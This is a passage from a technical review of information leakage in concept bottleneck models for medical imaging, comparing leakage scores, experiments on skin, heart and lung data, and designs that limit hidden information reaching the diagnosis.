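The numerator, Δᵢ, is the extra information about the label that the predicted concept contains compared with the true concept. The score divides this by *H*(*Y*), the entropy of the label, to give a fraction of the total information in the label. If the predicted concept contains less information about the label than the true one, the score is zero.

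In the earlier example, where the predicted value for the listed finding C also reveals the unlisted finding U, *H*(*Y*) is 0.811 bits. The predicted value gives all 0.811 bits of information about *Y*, while the true value gives only 0.311, so the CTL is 0.5/0.811, or about 0.62. The score would be the same if the encoder signalled U with a value of 0.11 instead of 0.4, because mutual information depends on whether the values can be distinguished, not on how far apart they are.

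The interconcept leakage (ICL) score makes the same comparison for a pair of concepts. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses this version, which differs slightly from the original in what it divides by:

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_{ij}}{\sqrt{H(\hat{C}_i)\,H(\hat{C}_j)}}\right), \qquad \text{where } \Delta_{ij} = I(\hat{C}_i;\hat{C}_j) - I(C_i;C_j)$$

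In real data, the predicted values are continuous and almost never identical for two images, so we can't calculate mutual information by counting cases in a table. Parisini and colleagues use the KSG estimator, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, which uses distances between neighbouring data points. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, it works roughly like this. Suppose half of all patients have the disease. For a patient with the disease, the method finds the three other diseased patients with the closest predicted values, then counts all other patients within that distance, diseased or not. If there are about six, the predicted value gives no information about the disease at that point, but if there are only the three diseased patients, it identifies the disease. The estimator combines these counts for all patients.

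Using three neighbours keeps the estimate local but makes it noisy. The scores replace negative results with zero, so the noise doesn't cancel out and a model without leakage can get a slightly positive score.

Both scores treat the expert's labels as the truth, which is a more serious problem for clinical data. Suppose a finding occurs in half of all patients and determines the disease exactly, but readers record it wrongly in 10% of images. The recorded labels then contain only 0.53 bits about the disease. An encoder that detects the finding perfectly contains 1 bit, so its CTL is 0.47, even though it encodes nothing beyond the finding. Coarse labels have a similar effect. If spiculation is labelled only yes or no, a predicted value that correctly reflects its degree can also count as leakage. A high CTL on a finding that radiologists often disagree about, such as lobulation, may therefore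 be partly due to poor labels.

### What a failed correction proves

Leakage can also be scored by the accuracy a model loses when someone corrects all its concepts, which is the test that exposed the leaking 3dshapes model. Unlike mutual information, this score depends on how the label head uses the concept values. Parisini and colleagues describe a poor response to correction as a sign of leakage with perfect specificity but poor sensitivity, meaning that a poor response reliably indicates leakage but a good response doesn't rule it out.

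A drop in accuracy when true concept values replace predicted ones is reliable evidence of leakage. Without leakage, the predicted values are at best a noisy copy of the true ones, so the correction shouldn't make a head that uses them as intended less accurate. If accuracy falls, the predicted values must have contained something useful that the correction removed. This assumes that the head can handle clean values. If an encoder always output values between 0.45 and 0.55 for one finding, the head might give that finding a very large weight, and a corrected value of 0 or 1 could then outweigh the other findings even without leakage. This should be rare in an accurate model, because the concept loss pushes correct predictions toward 0 and 1.

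A good response proves much less, as a second hypothetical example shows. A disease occurs only when two listed findings, A and B, are both present. Each is present in half of all patients, independently of the other. For B, the encoder outputs 0.9 when B is present and 0.1 when it is absent. For A, it outputs 0.95 when both findings are present, 0.85 when only A is present, and 0.1 when A is absent. The head diagnoses the disease when the two values add up to more than 1.5.

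The model is right for every patient. It is still right after a full correction, because the true values add up to 2 in patients with the disease and to at most 1 in everyone else. Yet the predicted value of A alone determines the diagnosis. Its CTL is 0.62, the same as for C, and the ICL of the pair is about 0.41 by the formula above. Correction doesn't reveal the leakage because the true values of A and B together supply everything the leaked information did.

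### Impurity scores

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed two earlier scores in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023). To compute one of these, the oracle impurity score, researchers train small models to predict each true concept from each predicted concept, then repeat this with the true concepts as inputs. The score measures the difference between the two sets of results, from 0 when the predicted concepts are exactly as informative about one another as the true ones to 1 in the worst case.

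This calculation doesn't use the label, so the score misses information about anything that isn't on the list of concepts. In the example with C and U, the predicted value of C perfectly separates patients with C from those without it, as the true value does. The oracle impurity score is therefore 0, although the CTL is 0.62.

The impurity score can also be high without any leakage. It squares the differences between the two tables, so too little information in a predicted concept raises it just as too much does. Debole and colleagues computed it for five models on photographs of celebrities and found that the lower a model's concept score, the higher its impurity. The model with the best concept score (0.75) had an impurity of 0.13, and the one with the worst (0.32) had an impurity of 0.20. On these photographs, the impurity score therefore added little to the concept score.

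The niche impurity score measures information that several concepts carry jointly. Each true concept has a niche, which is the set of predicted concepts most closely related to it. A classifier predicts the true concept from all the predicted concepts outside its niche, and the score is the classifier's AUROC averaged over all concepts and over stricter and looser definitions of the niche. A value near 0.5 means that the concepts outside the niche contain no information about the true concept. The score can detect a signal that no single value contains, such as one that depends on whether two values agree. But its definition includes no baseline from the true concepts, so findings that really do occur together can raise it.

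Neither impurity score depends on where in the image a concept's value comes from. Raman and colleagues computed both scores for models of different depths on their computer-drawn images with two shapes. The scores indicated no impurity in any of the models, although pixels outside a concept's region could change its value far more in some models than in others. The scores use only the predicted and true concepts for the unmodified test images, and these matched. Raman and colleagues regard their own tests, which alter the images, as a complement to the scores.

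### What the predictions add to the full list of findings

A different approach is to ask how much the predicted concepts reveal about the diagnosis to someone who already knows the true value of every concept. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as this conditional mutual information:

$$I(Y;\hat{C}\mid C) = H(Y\mid C) - H(Y\mid \hat{C}, C)$$

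One method estimates leakage with decision trees. It first trains a tree on the true yes-or-no concepts, which divides the patients into groups, or leaves. Within each leaf, it then tries to divide the patients further using the predicted probabilities of the concepts used to reach that leaf. The new branches must meet the same minimum group size as the first tree, so any further division must come from extra information in the probabilities, not from a looser limit. The resulting reduction in entropy is the estimate of leakage in that leaf.

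In the example with C and U, the first tree splits on C. All patients with C have the disease, so that leaf needs no further split. Half of the patients without C have the disease, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty in their leaf. Splitting that leaf where the predicted value of C is 0.25 removes all of the uncertainty. The leaf contains half of all patients, so the leakage is 0.5 bits overall, which matches the exact calculation.

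This tree-based method can show which patients the hidden information affects and how much of it there is. A clinician could learn, for example, that a model uses leaked information only for lesions with smooth margins. But each branch of the tree compares one value with one cut-off, so the method needs many branches to capture a signal that depends on the difference between two values. With a long list of findings, many leaves would also contain too few patients to split further.

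Makonnen and colleagues estimate the same quantity with two classifiers. One predicts the label from the true concepts, and the other from both the true and predicted concepts. The average log-loss of each classifier estimates the remaining uncertainty about the label, and the difference between the two losses is the leakage. Since log-loss penalises overconfident predictions, they first rescale the classifiers' probabilities to match how often the predictions are right.

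The method was tested mainly on artificial data, with "predicted" concepts constructed to control the amount of hidden information. The tests covered 30 levels of leakage, with 500 to 10,000 examples and 50 or 200 concepts. The estimates generally fell when leakage fell, most consistently with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, so the size of a single estimate is less reliable than a trend. A preliminary test on jointly trained concept bottleneck models also showed the expected pattern.

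The conditional measure can give a very different answer from CTL. For a single concept, the two are related by

$$I(\hat{C}_i;Y) - I(C_i;Y) = I(Y;\hat{C}_i\mid C_i) - I(Y;C_i\mid\hat{C}_i)$$

The left side is the numerator of CTL. The first term on the right is the information the prediction adds to the true value, and the second is the information it has lost. CTL therefore measures net leakage. An encoder that often misses a finding but also passes on some hidden information can have a CTL of zero, while the conditional measure still counts that information.

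Conversely, the conditional measure is zero whenever the true concepts together determine the diagnosis, as in the example with A and B, however much any one predicted concept reveals. The shared attribute lists in CUB determine the species, so by this definition no model measured against those lists can leak. Using the labels for individual photographs instead changes the result. Saralajew and colleagues found that classifiers given those labels identify the species in at most 37.5% of photographs. A separate classifier, or probe, identified it in about 72% from the concept scores of a model built on a standard ResNet50 network. They don't treat 37.5% as a strict limit, since a single crowdworker labelled each photograph and a model may pick up real evidence that the yes-or-no labels leave out.

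### Tests with irrelevant concepts

Another way to look for leakage is to see how well a model does with concepts that shouldn't help it. Debole and colleagues rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. They train one linear classifier on the predicted value of the first concept and another on its true value, then repeat this with the first two concepts, the first three, and so on up to all *k*. With *ℓ* concepts, the gap is the F1 of the classifier on predicted values minus the F1 of the one on true values. Their score averages the gaps and counts any negative gap as zero:

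$$\mathrm{LEAK} = \frac{1}{k\,Z}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\mathrm{gap}_\ell,\,0)$$

The constant *Z* is the largest possible average gap, so the score runs from 0 to 1. On the celebrity photographs, a concept bottleneck model with expert labels scored 0.41. A version trained on a vision-language model's yes-or-no answers scored 0.99, although both models had an F1 of 0.95 on the task. On simple computer-drawn shapes, the model with expert labels scored 0.18 even though its concept AUROC was 0.99.

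Debole and colleagues note that their score may be zero when one concept's value contains information about another in a non-linear form, because a linear classifier may not be able to use it. The score also depends on the order of the concepts. In the example with A and B, the two findings correlate equally with the disease, so either can come first. If A comes first, its predicted value alone gives a perfect diagnosis and the score is 1. If B comes first, neither step shows a gap and the score is 0.

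Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025), in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a measure called Irrelevant Concept Contribution. They use it to examine whether relevant information supports a model's decisions, and to compare bottleneck designs, training methods and ways of reaching a decision. It suits models with long concept lists, where many small contributions from unrelated concepts can add up to a correct answer. But it is unlikely to detect hidden information in a relevant concept. The margin of a breast lesion is relevant to a cancer diagnosis, so its contribution would look legitimate even if the predicted value also reflected calcifications.

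The two hypothetical examples separate most of these measures.

| Measure | Unlisted finding U leaks through C | Listed finding B leaks through A |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | 0.62 | 0.62 for A |
| ICL | No pair to compare | 0.41 |
| Oracle impurity score | 0 | Above 0 |
| Conditional mutual information | 0.5 bits | 0 |
| Accuracy lost under full correction | 25 points | 0 |
| LEAK | 1 | 0 or 1, depending on the order |

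Only CTL gives both models the same clearly positive result. It is therefore good for detecting leakage in general, but it doesn't distinguish a model that misdiagnoses patients after a correction from one that doesn't.

### Do the scores predict what happens under correction?

Parisini and colleagues compared their CTL and ICL scores with the accuracy that models lost under correction in eight dataset settings. They found that both scores strongly predicted the loss overall, and did so better than existing measures such as the oracle impurity score. The relationship was weaker on HAM10K, the skin-lesion dataset also known as HAM10000, where the correlation with the loss was 0.49 for CTL, 0.41 for ICL and −0.06 for the oracle impurity score.

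On skin lesions, the impurity score did not predict which models would respond badly to correction. One likely reason is that it doesn't use the diagnosis. CTL and ICL were useful, but a correlation of 0.49 leaves most of the variation between models unexplained. A developer could use them to choose which models to examine first, but would still have to test the response to correction directly.

The comparison may also underrate CTL and ICL, because the loss under correction is an insensitive test for leakage. For a model like the one with findings A and B, CTL correctly indicates leakage while the loss is zero, which lowers the correlation. The results therefore show only how well the scores predict one harmful consequence of leakage, not how well they detect leakage in general.

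### Concept vectors and models that bypass their concepts

Estimates of mutual information become unreliable when a model represents each concept by a vector, as a concept embedding model (CEM) does. The KSG estimator needs data points with close neighbours. Ten evenly spaced points put a neighbour within 0.1 of any value between 0 and 1. Covering every combination of 16 such values equally densely would take 10¹⁶ points, and medical datasets rarely contain more than a few hundred thousand images. The problem is less extreme in practice because real vectors don't fill the whole space, but the nearest patients may still be too far away to show what a small difference in the vector means. A low estimate could therefore result from too little data, even if the model leaks.

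The effect of correcting a concept is also harder to interpret in concept embedding models (CEMs). For each concept, a CEM computes two vectors from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects between them. The selected vector still depends on the image, so it can contain hidden information that keeps the diagnosis accurate after the correction.

Probes partly avoid this problem because they only have to predict a label, which takes less data than estimating mutual information in many dimensions. Saralajew and colleagues tried and failed to reconstruct the predictions of CEMs from the concept scores that these models display, and traced the missing information about the species to the embedding vectors. But a failed probe is weak evidence that information is absent, since a more powerful one might find it.

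A low leakage score can also come from a model that doesn't use its concepts. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, computed CTL and ICL for four kinds of concept-based model. The energy-based concept bottleneck model scored close to zero, but it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts. The lung-nodule network of Ali and colleagues, whose diagnoses didn't change when they set every concept to zero, could also score low for this reason. Developers who report a low CTL or ICL therefore also need to show that changing the concepts changes the diagnosis.

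## Does a mismatch between concepts and diagnosis cause leakage in practice?

In theory, when a list of concepts leaves out information needed for the diagnosis, training rewards the encoder for putting that information into the remaining concepts. Parisini and colleagues tested whether this happens in trained models by removing concepts from complete lists on five datasets, and leakage rose almost every time. Only one of the five contains medical images, though, and the way its concepts were labelled limits what we can conclude about clinical practice.

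### Removing concepts

Three of the datasets are artificial. In TabularToy, each example is a row of seven numbers, and the label is "yes" if at least two of three yes-or-no concepts are true. dSprites and 3dshapes contain images of computer-drawn shapes. The other two datasets are CUB, which contains bird photographs, and HAM10K, where the task is to tell benign from malignant skin lesions.

Parisini and colleagues first trained a label head on the true concepts, once with the full list and once with a shortened one. The head's accuracy with each list measures how well those concepts determine the label.

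| Dataset | Concepts kept | Accuracy with all true concepts | Accuracy with those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 2 of 3 | 1.000 | 0.786 |
| dSprites | 3 of 5 | 1.000 | 0.749 |
| 3dshapes | 4 of 6 | 1.000 | 0.655 |
| CUB (birds) | 22 of 112 | 1.000 | 0.836 |
| HAM10K (skin lesions) | 10 of 18 | 0.999 | 0.840 |

The drop is easiest to follow in TabularToy. The two remaining concepts agree in about 58% of examples, where they determine the label. In the other 42%, the label depends on the missing concept, and the head can do no better than chance. Its expected accuracy is therefore about 79%, close to the measured figure.

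The researchers then trained soft CBMs, which pass on probabilities, with each list. They used a low, an intermediate and a high value of λ, the weight on concept errors, for each of the five datasets, which gave 15 comparisons. They counted leakage as higher only if one of the two scores, CTL or ICL, was clearly higher and the other was not clearly lower. By this rule, the shortened list produced more leakage in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

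The CTL score is an average over the concepts in a model, so it could rise partly because the removed concepts had the most legitimate information about the label. Model accuracy doesn't have this weakness. With a low λ, models with the shortened list were about as accurate as models with the full one. On the artificial data, that accuracy is far higher than the remaining true concepts allow, so the extra information must have leaked. With a high λ, accuracy fell. An incomplete list therefore encourages leakage, and the strength of the concept supervision affects whether the missing information leaks or is lost.

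### Where the skin-lesion labels came from

The 0.999 for HAM10K would be remarkable for ordinary clinical labels, because it would mean that 18 visible features are enough to tell whether a lesion is malignant almost every time. In their appendix, Parisini and colleagues trace the labels to *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024). For that study, Chanda and colleagues told 14 dermatologists the biopsy diagnosis of each lesion and asked them to explain it by choosing features from a list.

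The list has ten signs of melanoma and eight signs of a nevus (an ordinary mole). All but one of the nevus signs imply that the lesion has no distinct melanoma features. A dermatologist would therefore explain a melanoma with signs from one part of the list and a nevus with signs from the other, so the choice of signs reveals the diagnosis. The exception, "melanoma simulator", reveals it even more directly. It means a nevus that looks like a melanoma, and a dermatologist can be sure of that only after learning that the lesion is not a melanoma.

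The same features indicate the diagnosis much less reliably when the people choosing them don't already know it. Chanda and colleagues also asked 109 clinicians to diagnose lesions and explain their diagnoses with features from this list. The clinicians' balanced accuracy was 66.2%. When two clinicians assessed the same image, the average overlap between their chosen features was 0.28, where 1 means identical choices. These clinicians varied in experience, while the 14 annotators were all board-certified, so knowing the diagnosis may not explain the whole difference. A computer system that predicted the features from the image and diagnosed melanoma when it found at least two melanoma signs reached a balanced accuracy of 81%.

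The 0.999 is therefore mostly a product of how the dermatologists labelled the images. This doesn't invalidate the removal experiment, which needed to start with a nearly complete list. Going by the abbreviations in the appendix, Parisini and colleagues removed six melanoma signs, such as grey patterns and white lines, and two nevus signs, one of them "melanoma simulator". A melanoma labelled only with grey patterns and a nevus labelled only as a melanoma simulator would then both have empty lists, so a model could tell them apart only by using information from outside the lists.

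But the experiment doesn't measure how complete a list of findings is when readers don't know the diagnosis, and such a list would probably be incomplete from the start. The leakage scores also count any knowledge of the biopsy that influenced the labels as legitimate information, so the skin models could contain more hidden information than the scores indicate.

The size of the dataset is also unclear. Parisini and colleagues list 6,498 images, but Chanda and colleagues labelled 3,611, and only 3,445 remained after the preprocessing by Patrício and colleagues that the appendix cites.

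### Three other causes

A model can leak information even when its list of concepts is complete. Parisini and colleagues identified three further causes of leakage. The first is a label head too simple for the task. A linear head can't represent a rule such as "diseased if exactly one of two findings is present". If the encoder can detect both findings, it can compute the combination and pass the result to the head through a concept value.

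To test this, the researchers made the labels of the three artificial datasets depend on the concepts in a more complicated way and kept the head linear. The head's accuracy when given the true concepts fell from 1.000 to 0.687 on TabularToy, 0.807 on dSprites and 0.859 on 3dshapes. Leakage was higher in 7 of 9 model classes, and a high λ was generally not enough to compensate. They couldn't repeat the test on birds or skin lesions, because a linear head already predicts those labels almost perfectly.

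The TabularToy figure is doubtful. The paper's new rule makes the label "yes" when *c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ − *c*₁*c*₂ is at least 2, which happens when the third concept and at least one of the others are true. A linear head can represent that rule exactly by checking whether *c*₁ + *c*₂ + 2*c*₃ is at least 3, so it should have been right every time. Either the printed rule is wrong or the head was badly trained. Without the three TabularToy classes, at least four of the remaining six still showed more leakage.

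Weak concept supervision also causes leakage. Leakage fell as λ rose, but never reached zero. Beyond a λ of about 10, training often went wrong. On TabularToy, only three of five runs at each of the highest settings reached 90% accuracy, and on 3dshapes leakage rose again. The two 3dshapes models described earlier differed only in λ, and the one with a λ of 0.01 lost accuracy under full correction while the one with a λ of 0.1 did not.

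Leakage also increases when the concept values carry more information than the labels, as probabilities and especially logits do when the labels are only yes or no. Two TabularToy models with a λ of 5, one using probabilities and the other logits, were both 99% accurate. Correcting every concept left the probability model's accuracy unchanged but lowered the logit model's by 30 points. Raising λ also reduced leakage less in logit models.

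These causes are hard to tell apart in a finished model. Parisini and colleagues note that an incomplete concept list and an overly simple head both lower accuracy and raise leakage scores in a similar way.

### Heart volumes without a scale

In cardiac ultrasound, the concepts can determine the answer exactly. The ejection fraction is the percentage of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Clinicians calculate it from the chamber's volume when full (end-diastolic) and after it contracts (end-systolic):

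$$\text{EF} = 100 \times \frac{V_{\text{full}} - V_{\text{contracted}}}{V_{\text{full}}}$$

In *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode*, Han and Kim (2026) built a concept bottleneck model on these two volumes. The encoder estimates the volume at 16 points in a short video, and the model applies the formula to the largest and smallest estimates to get the ejection fraction. The concept list is complete, the label head is exact, and there is no side channel.

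One version of the model was trained only to predict the ejection fraction, without the true volumes. On 1,276 test videos, its average error was 6.9 percentage points, about the same as the 7.1 of a network that predicted the ejection fraction directly. But its volume estimates for the full heart all lay between 1.6 and 2.0 millilitres, while the true average was 91.6. Its estimates for the contracted heart lay between 0.6 and 1.4 millilitres, while the true average was 43.7.

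Training didn't prevent this because multiplying both volumes by the same number leaves the ejection fraction unchanged, so a loss based only on ejection fraction can't determine the scale of the volumes. For example, volumes of 120 and 60 millilitres give an ejection fraction of 50%, and so do volumes of 1.8 and 0.9.

Han and Kim had a related problem in an earlier design. They added a penalty for predicting the wrong ratio between the two volumes, but this ratio is 1 minus the ejection fraction written as a decimal, so the penalty repeated the loss they already had. The concept error looked low throughout training because they measured it in relative units.

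Supervision in millilitres largely fixed the scale. The average error fell from 89.8 to 25.8 millilitres for the full heart and from 43.0 to 16.0 for the contracted one. The error in the ejection fraction rose by 0.4 points, more than the 0.13-point difference between two otherwise similar runs. The predictions still had only about half the true spread, and a stronger penalty didn't help.

Han and Kim did not measure leakage. They argue that it can't explain their result, because two volumes fully determine the label and the concept layer carries too little information rather than too much. This is correct under the conditional definition of leakage, since nothing else can add information about the ejection fraction once the true volumes are known. CTL measures each concept separately, so it might give a different result. The predicted volume of the full heart hardly varies, so the ejection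 fraction depends mostly on the other predicted volume, which therefore tracks the ejection fraction more than actual volume.

This fault would matter as soon as a clinician used the model. If the model predicts end-diastolic and end-systolic volumes of 1.8 and 0.9 millilitres, and a cardiologist corrects only the first to 120, the formula gives an ejection fraction of 99%. A complete list of concepts doesn't prevent this, because the cause is a lack of concept supervision.

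### Six findings for a lung nodule

For lung nodules, the list of findings may be incomplete. In *Certified, Not Explained*, Parveen and Zia (2026) predicted malignancy from the six LIDC-IDRI properties that radiologists score from 1 to 5, leaving out calcification and internal structure. The label head is a logistic regression on the six predicted values, with no side channel. The label again comes from the radiologists' malignancy ratings.

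The study used 764 nodules from 348 patients and trained 15 models, three for each of five ways of splitting the patients. The bottleneck model's AUROC was 0.843, compared with 0.908 for an ordinary convolutional network that diagnosed directly from the image. Part of this gap comes from the choice of encoder. The table compares three encoders with and without the bottleneck. The first row is for a bottleneck built on Mamba, a recent type of sequence model, with a mechanism that ignores parts of the image.

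| Encoder | AUROC with six concepts | AUROC without a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.843 | 0.869 |
| Convolutional network | 0.845 | 0.908 |
| Vision transformer | 0.873 | 0.876 |

The list of concepts is the same in every row, but the drop in accuracy from using the bottleneck ranges from 0.3 to 6 points, so it is a poor measure of how much the list leaves out. Replacing all six predicted values with the radiologists' ratings is more informative, and raised the average AUROC to 0.890. An ordinary network given the image still did slightly better, which suggests that the image contains relevant information beyond the six ratings. The comparison is rough because Parveen and Zia fitted the label head to predicted values, not to the ratings.

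They tested for one of the two forms of leakage. They trained small classifiers on the model's internal features for each concept to predict the other five concepts. The average AUROC was only 0.005 higher than when they trained the classifiers on the true concepts instead, and the confidence interval included zero. They conclude that the concepts carry no more information about each other than real correlations between the findings imply.

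Other results from Parveen and Zia make this less reassuring. The features for a concept, such as spiculation, predicted that concept with an average AUROC of 0.694, barely better than the roughly 0.685 for the other five concepts. When Parveen and Zia adjusted the leakage score for how weakly the features predict their own concept, it was 0.597, where 0 would mean no excess leakage. The features may mostly reflect how suspicious a nodule looks overall, rather than the concept they are labelled with.

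One result may be a sign of concepts-task leakage, which the study did not measure. In one of the five patient groups, all three models gave better diagnoses from the predicted concepts than from the radiologists' ratings. In one example, the AUROC fell from 0.876 to 0.856 after all six concept values were corrected. An accurate model without leakage shouldn't get worse under full correction. Parveen and Zia say that leakage or an unusual set of ratings could explain the drop, and that they can't tell which. Each group had only 133 to 162 nodules, so the drop could also be due to chance.

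### Concepts tied to visible evidence

If a concept value depended only on the part of the image that shows the finding, it would have fewer opportunities to pick up hidden information. Parveen and Zia can guarantee part of this with a model that divides the image into 64 patches and closes about two thirds of them. When they replaced the contents of the closed patches with noise while keeping the same patches closed, neither the concepts nor the diagnosis changed in any of the 15 models.

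The guarantee doesn't show that the model has learned the finding. When the model was retrained with shuffled concept and malignancy labels, it could learn nothing about either, and its diagnoses were no better than chance. It still selected almost the same patches as before, because it had learned where to look from outlines of the nodules.

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to show the evidence for each concept separately in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their model, GenCBM, converts an image into the internal code of an image generator and predicts the concepts from that code. To show where a concept appears, it shifts the code in the direction that raises or lowers the concept, generates the altered image and marks the pixels that changed. It repeats this with shifts of different sizes and keeps the regions that change consistently.

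The researchers tested GenCBM on 3,611 skin images with seven melanoma-related concepts, and on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest x-rays with 14 abnormalities as concepts. GenCBM predicted the concepts about as well as the best earlier models, with an average F1 of 63% on the skin images and 39% on the x-rays. The researchers judged from examples that its maps were finer than those of other methods. They report no score for how accurately the maps locate the concepts, although dermatologists had marked the relevant regions on the skin images.

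The study can't show whether an incomplete concept list causes leakage. A fixed rule determines the diagnosis from the concepts: melanoma if the model finds at least two of the seven concepts, and an abnormal x-ray if it finds at least one of the 14. The x-ray concepts are therefore complete by definition. Neither task has a trained label head that could exploit small differences between concept values. Fang and colleagues call their concept space "information-complete", but they support this with concept scores and did not test for leakage. The skin concepts come from Chanda and colleagues, whose annotators knew the diagnosis.

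Even an accurate map would not show whether a concept value leaks information, because the value for an irregular border could depend only on pixels at the border and still be slightly higher when those pixels also show a sign of melanoma that is not on the concept list.

### Models without concept labels

The encoder of a label-free model learns from a vision-language model's similarity scores and never from the diagnosis. This doesn't prevent leakage, as the experiments with odd and even digits showed. Parisini and colleagues argue that label-free models should leak in the same way as other models trained in two stages. A similarity score depends on the whole image, including colours and textures that the concept's description doesn't mention. A label head can learn to recover some of that information by combining many of these scores.

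Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out an extreme version of this problem in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*. In many label-free models, both the step from image features to concepts and the step from concepts to label are linear. If *h* stands for the image features, the two steps collapse into one:

$$W_{\text{label}}\,(W_{\text{concept}}\,h) = W\,h$$

Suppose the image features are two numbers, *a* and *b*, and two meaningless concepts have the values *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. A head can recover *a* by averaging the two concepts. With enough different concepts, it can recover any weighted sum of the image features, whatever the concepts are called.

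The researchers confirmed this on photographs of 100 kinds of everyday objects and animals. Linear models were more than 85% accurate when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. When Tapli and colleagues made the first step non-linear, replacing sensible concepts with random strings lowered accuracy from about 85% to about 60%. The non-linear step therefore reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. Guessing would give 1%, and a random string describes nothing in a photograph, so the remaining accuracy came from hidden information. The researchers say their improved models need further testing for leakage.

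*Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) describes an earlier study that reached a similar conclusion. The earlier study's label head, trained on CLIP similarity scores, appeared to rely on irrelevant concepts. Accuracy against the true concepts was very low, in some cases close to zero. Debole and colleagues also used non-medical images when they measured extra leakage in some models without expert labels.

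For medical images, the evidence is indirect. Patrício and colleagues trained a linear head on CLIP's scores for skin concepts, and also turned the scores into yes-or-no findings for language models to interpret. On PH², balanced accuracy was 77.8% for the linear head and 52.6% for the better language model. The gap was about 10 points on Derm7pt and 5 on HAM10000. Leakage would produce this pattern, because thresholding removes most of the hidden information. But the study did not test for leakage, and the pattern could also arise because a trained head can learn which scores are reliable or because a badly chosen threshold removes legitimate information.

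A longer list of machine-generated concepts may not remove the incentive to leak. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that label-free models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks and infers that their lists are also incomplete. This is plausible, but inaccurate scores for the right concepts would also make the models less accurate.

As a better test, Parisini and colleagues suggest building a label-free model on a dataset that already has expert labels for the same concepts. Researchers could then compare the model's scores with those labels. Carefully labelled ultrasound or lung datasets would make this possible for clinical findings.

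### What researchers have measured on patients' images

Many statements about leakage in medical models still rest on reasoning or on data from outside medicine.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Removing concepts increases leakage | Measured on artificial data, birds and one set of skin images whose annotators knew the diagnosis |
| An overly simple label head increases leakage | Measured on artificial data only |
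| Without concept supervision, values lose their meaning even when the list is complete | Measured on heart ultrasound, but not as leakage |
| Lung findings carry little extra information about each other | Measured on CT scans, though an adjusted score points the other way |
| Lung findings carry extra information about malignancy | Not measured, with a possible sign in one patient group |
| Label-free models leak on medical images | Argued from their design and from results on everyday photographs |
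| A predicted tumour grade can hide signs of metastasis | A hypothetical example |

None of these studies measured concepts-task leakage on medical images whose annotators were unaware of the diagnosis. Researchers could test this directly by taking blinded labels, such as those Lai and colleagues collected for breast ultrasound, removing one field at a time, and measuring whether the remaining predicted concepts contain more information about the biopsy result.

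### A check to run first

A developer can look for a mismatch before training a concept encoder. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several label heads on the true concepts, starting with a linear one and moving to more flexible ones such as a small neural network. They also suggest training an ordinary network on the images to estimate how accurate any model could be. All of these need testing on patients outside the training data, because a flexible head can memorise rare combinations of findings. Eighteen yes-or-no concepts allow 262,144 combinations, far more than the number of patients in most medical datasets.

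The table gives four possible outcomes with invented accuracies.

| Linear head on true concepts | Flexible head on true concepts | Network on images | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 91% | The concepts are nearly sufficient |
| 75% | 90% | 91% | The linear head is too simple |
| 75% | 76% | 90% | The list leaves out important information |
| 75% | 76% | 77% | The images don't settle the diagnosis |

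The image network is needed to tell the last two rows apart, because a low score for the flexible head could mean either that findings are missing from the list or that nobody could make the diagnosis from this kind of image. Two models can also be equally accurate but right about different patients, so for a more direct test, the developer can train a third model on the image and the true concepts together. If it clearly beats the flexible head, the image adds information that the listed findings don't.

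In this check, random labelling errors make a complete concept list look incomplete, because the image then supplies correct information where the labels are wrong. If annotators know the diagnosis, the check fails to detect missing concepts, and the skin-lesion labels would have passed it with 99.9%.

If only the linear head fails, the developer can use a more flexible one, though this makes the step from findings to diagnosis less transparent. If every head fails and no further concepts are available, Parisini and colleagues advise concluding that the dataset doesn't suit a concept-based approach. Passing the check rules out only one cause of leakage. Their models leaked even with complete concept lists when λ was low, so the finished model still needs a leakage test.

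## Which designs limit leakage, and what do they give up?

Designs differ in how much information beyond the named concepts can reach the diagnosis. They range from passing on only a yes or no for each finding to passing on a vector of unnamed numbers. When the list of concepts is incomplete, each design must give up either some accuracy or a full explanation of the diagnosis.

### Yes-or-no concepts and separate training

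The strictest design combines hard concepts with independent training. The encoder never learns from diagnoses, so training doesn't reward it for encoding them, and the head receives only a yes or no for each finding. In the example with listed finding C and unlisted finding U, the leaky encoder gave C a value of 0.4 in patients who had only U and 0.1 in patients who had neither. Both values round to "no", so the head can't distinguish the two groups. Accuracy falls from 100% in the leaky model to 75%, the most that the true value of C allows.

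Separate training and rounding are not enough on their own. A jointly trained encoder can still pass information about U through rounded values by marking C as present whenever U is. Separate training without rounding leaves small differences between values that the head may use. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) trained the two parts of a bird model separately, using the attributes recorded for each photograph instead of the usual majority vote. The model identified 47% of the birds from its predicted attributes but only 37% from the recorded ones. The predicted values must have contained information about the species that the recorded ones did not, probably because the encoder had learned what is typical of each species.

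Hard concepts also discard the encoder's uncertainty. Havasi and colleagues keep some of it by drawing a random yes or no for each concept according to its predicted probability. The head diagnoses from these values, and the model averages the results over 200 draws:

$$p(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p(c\mid x)}\big[\,p(y\mid c)\,\big]$$

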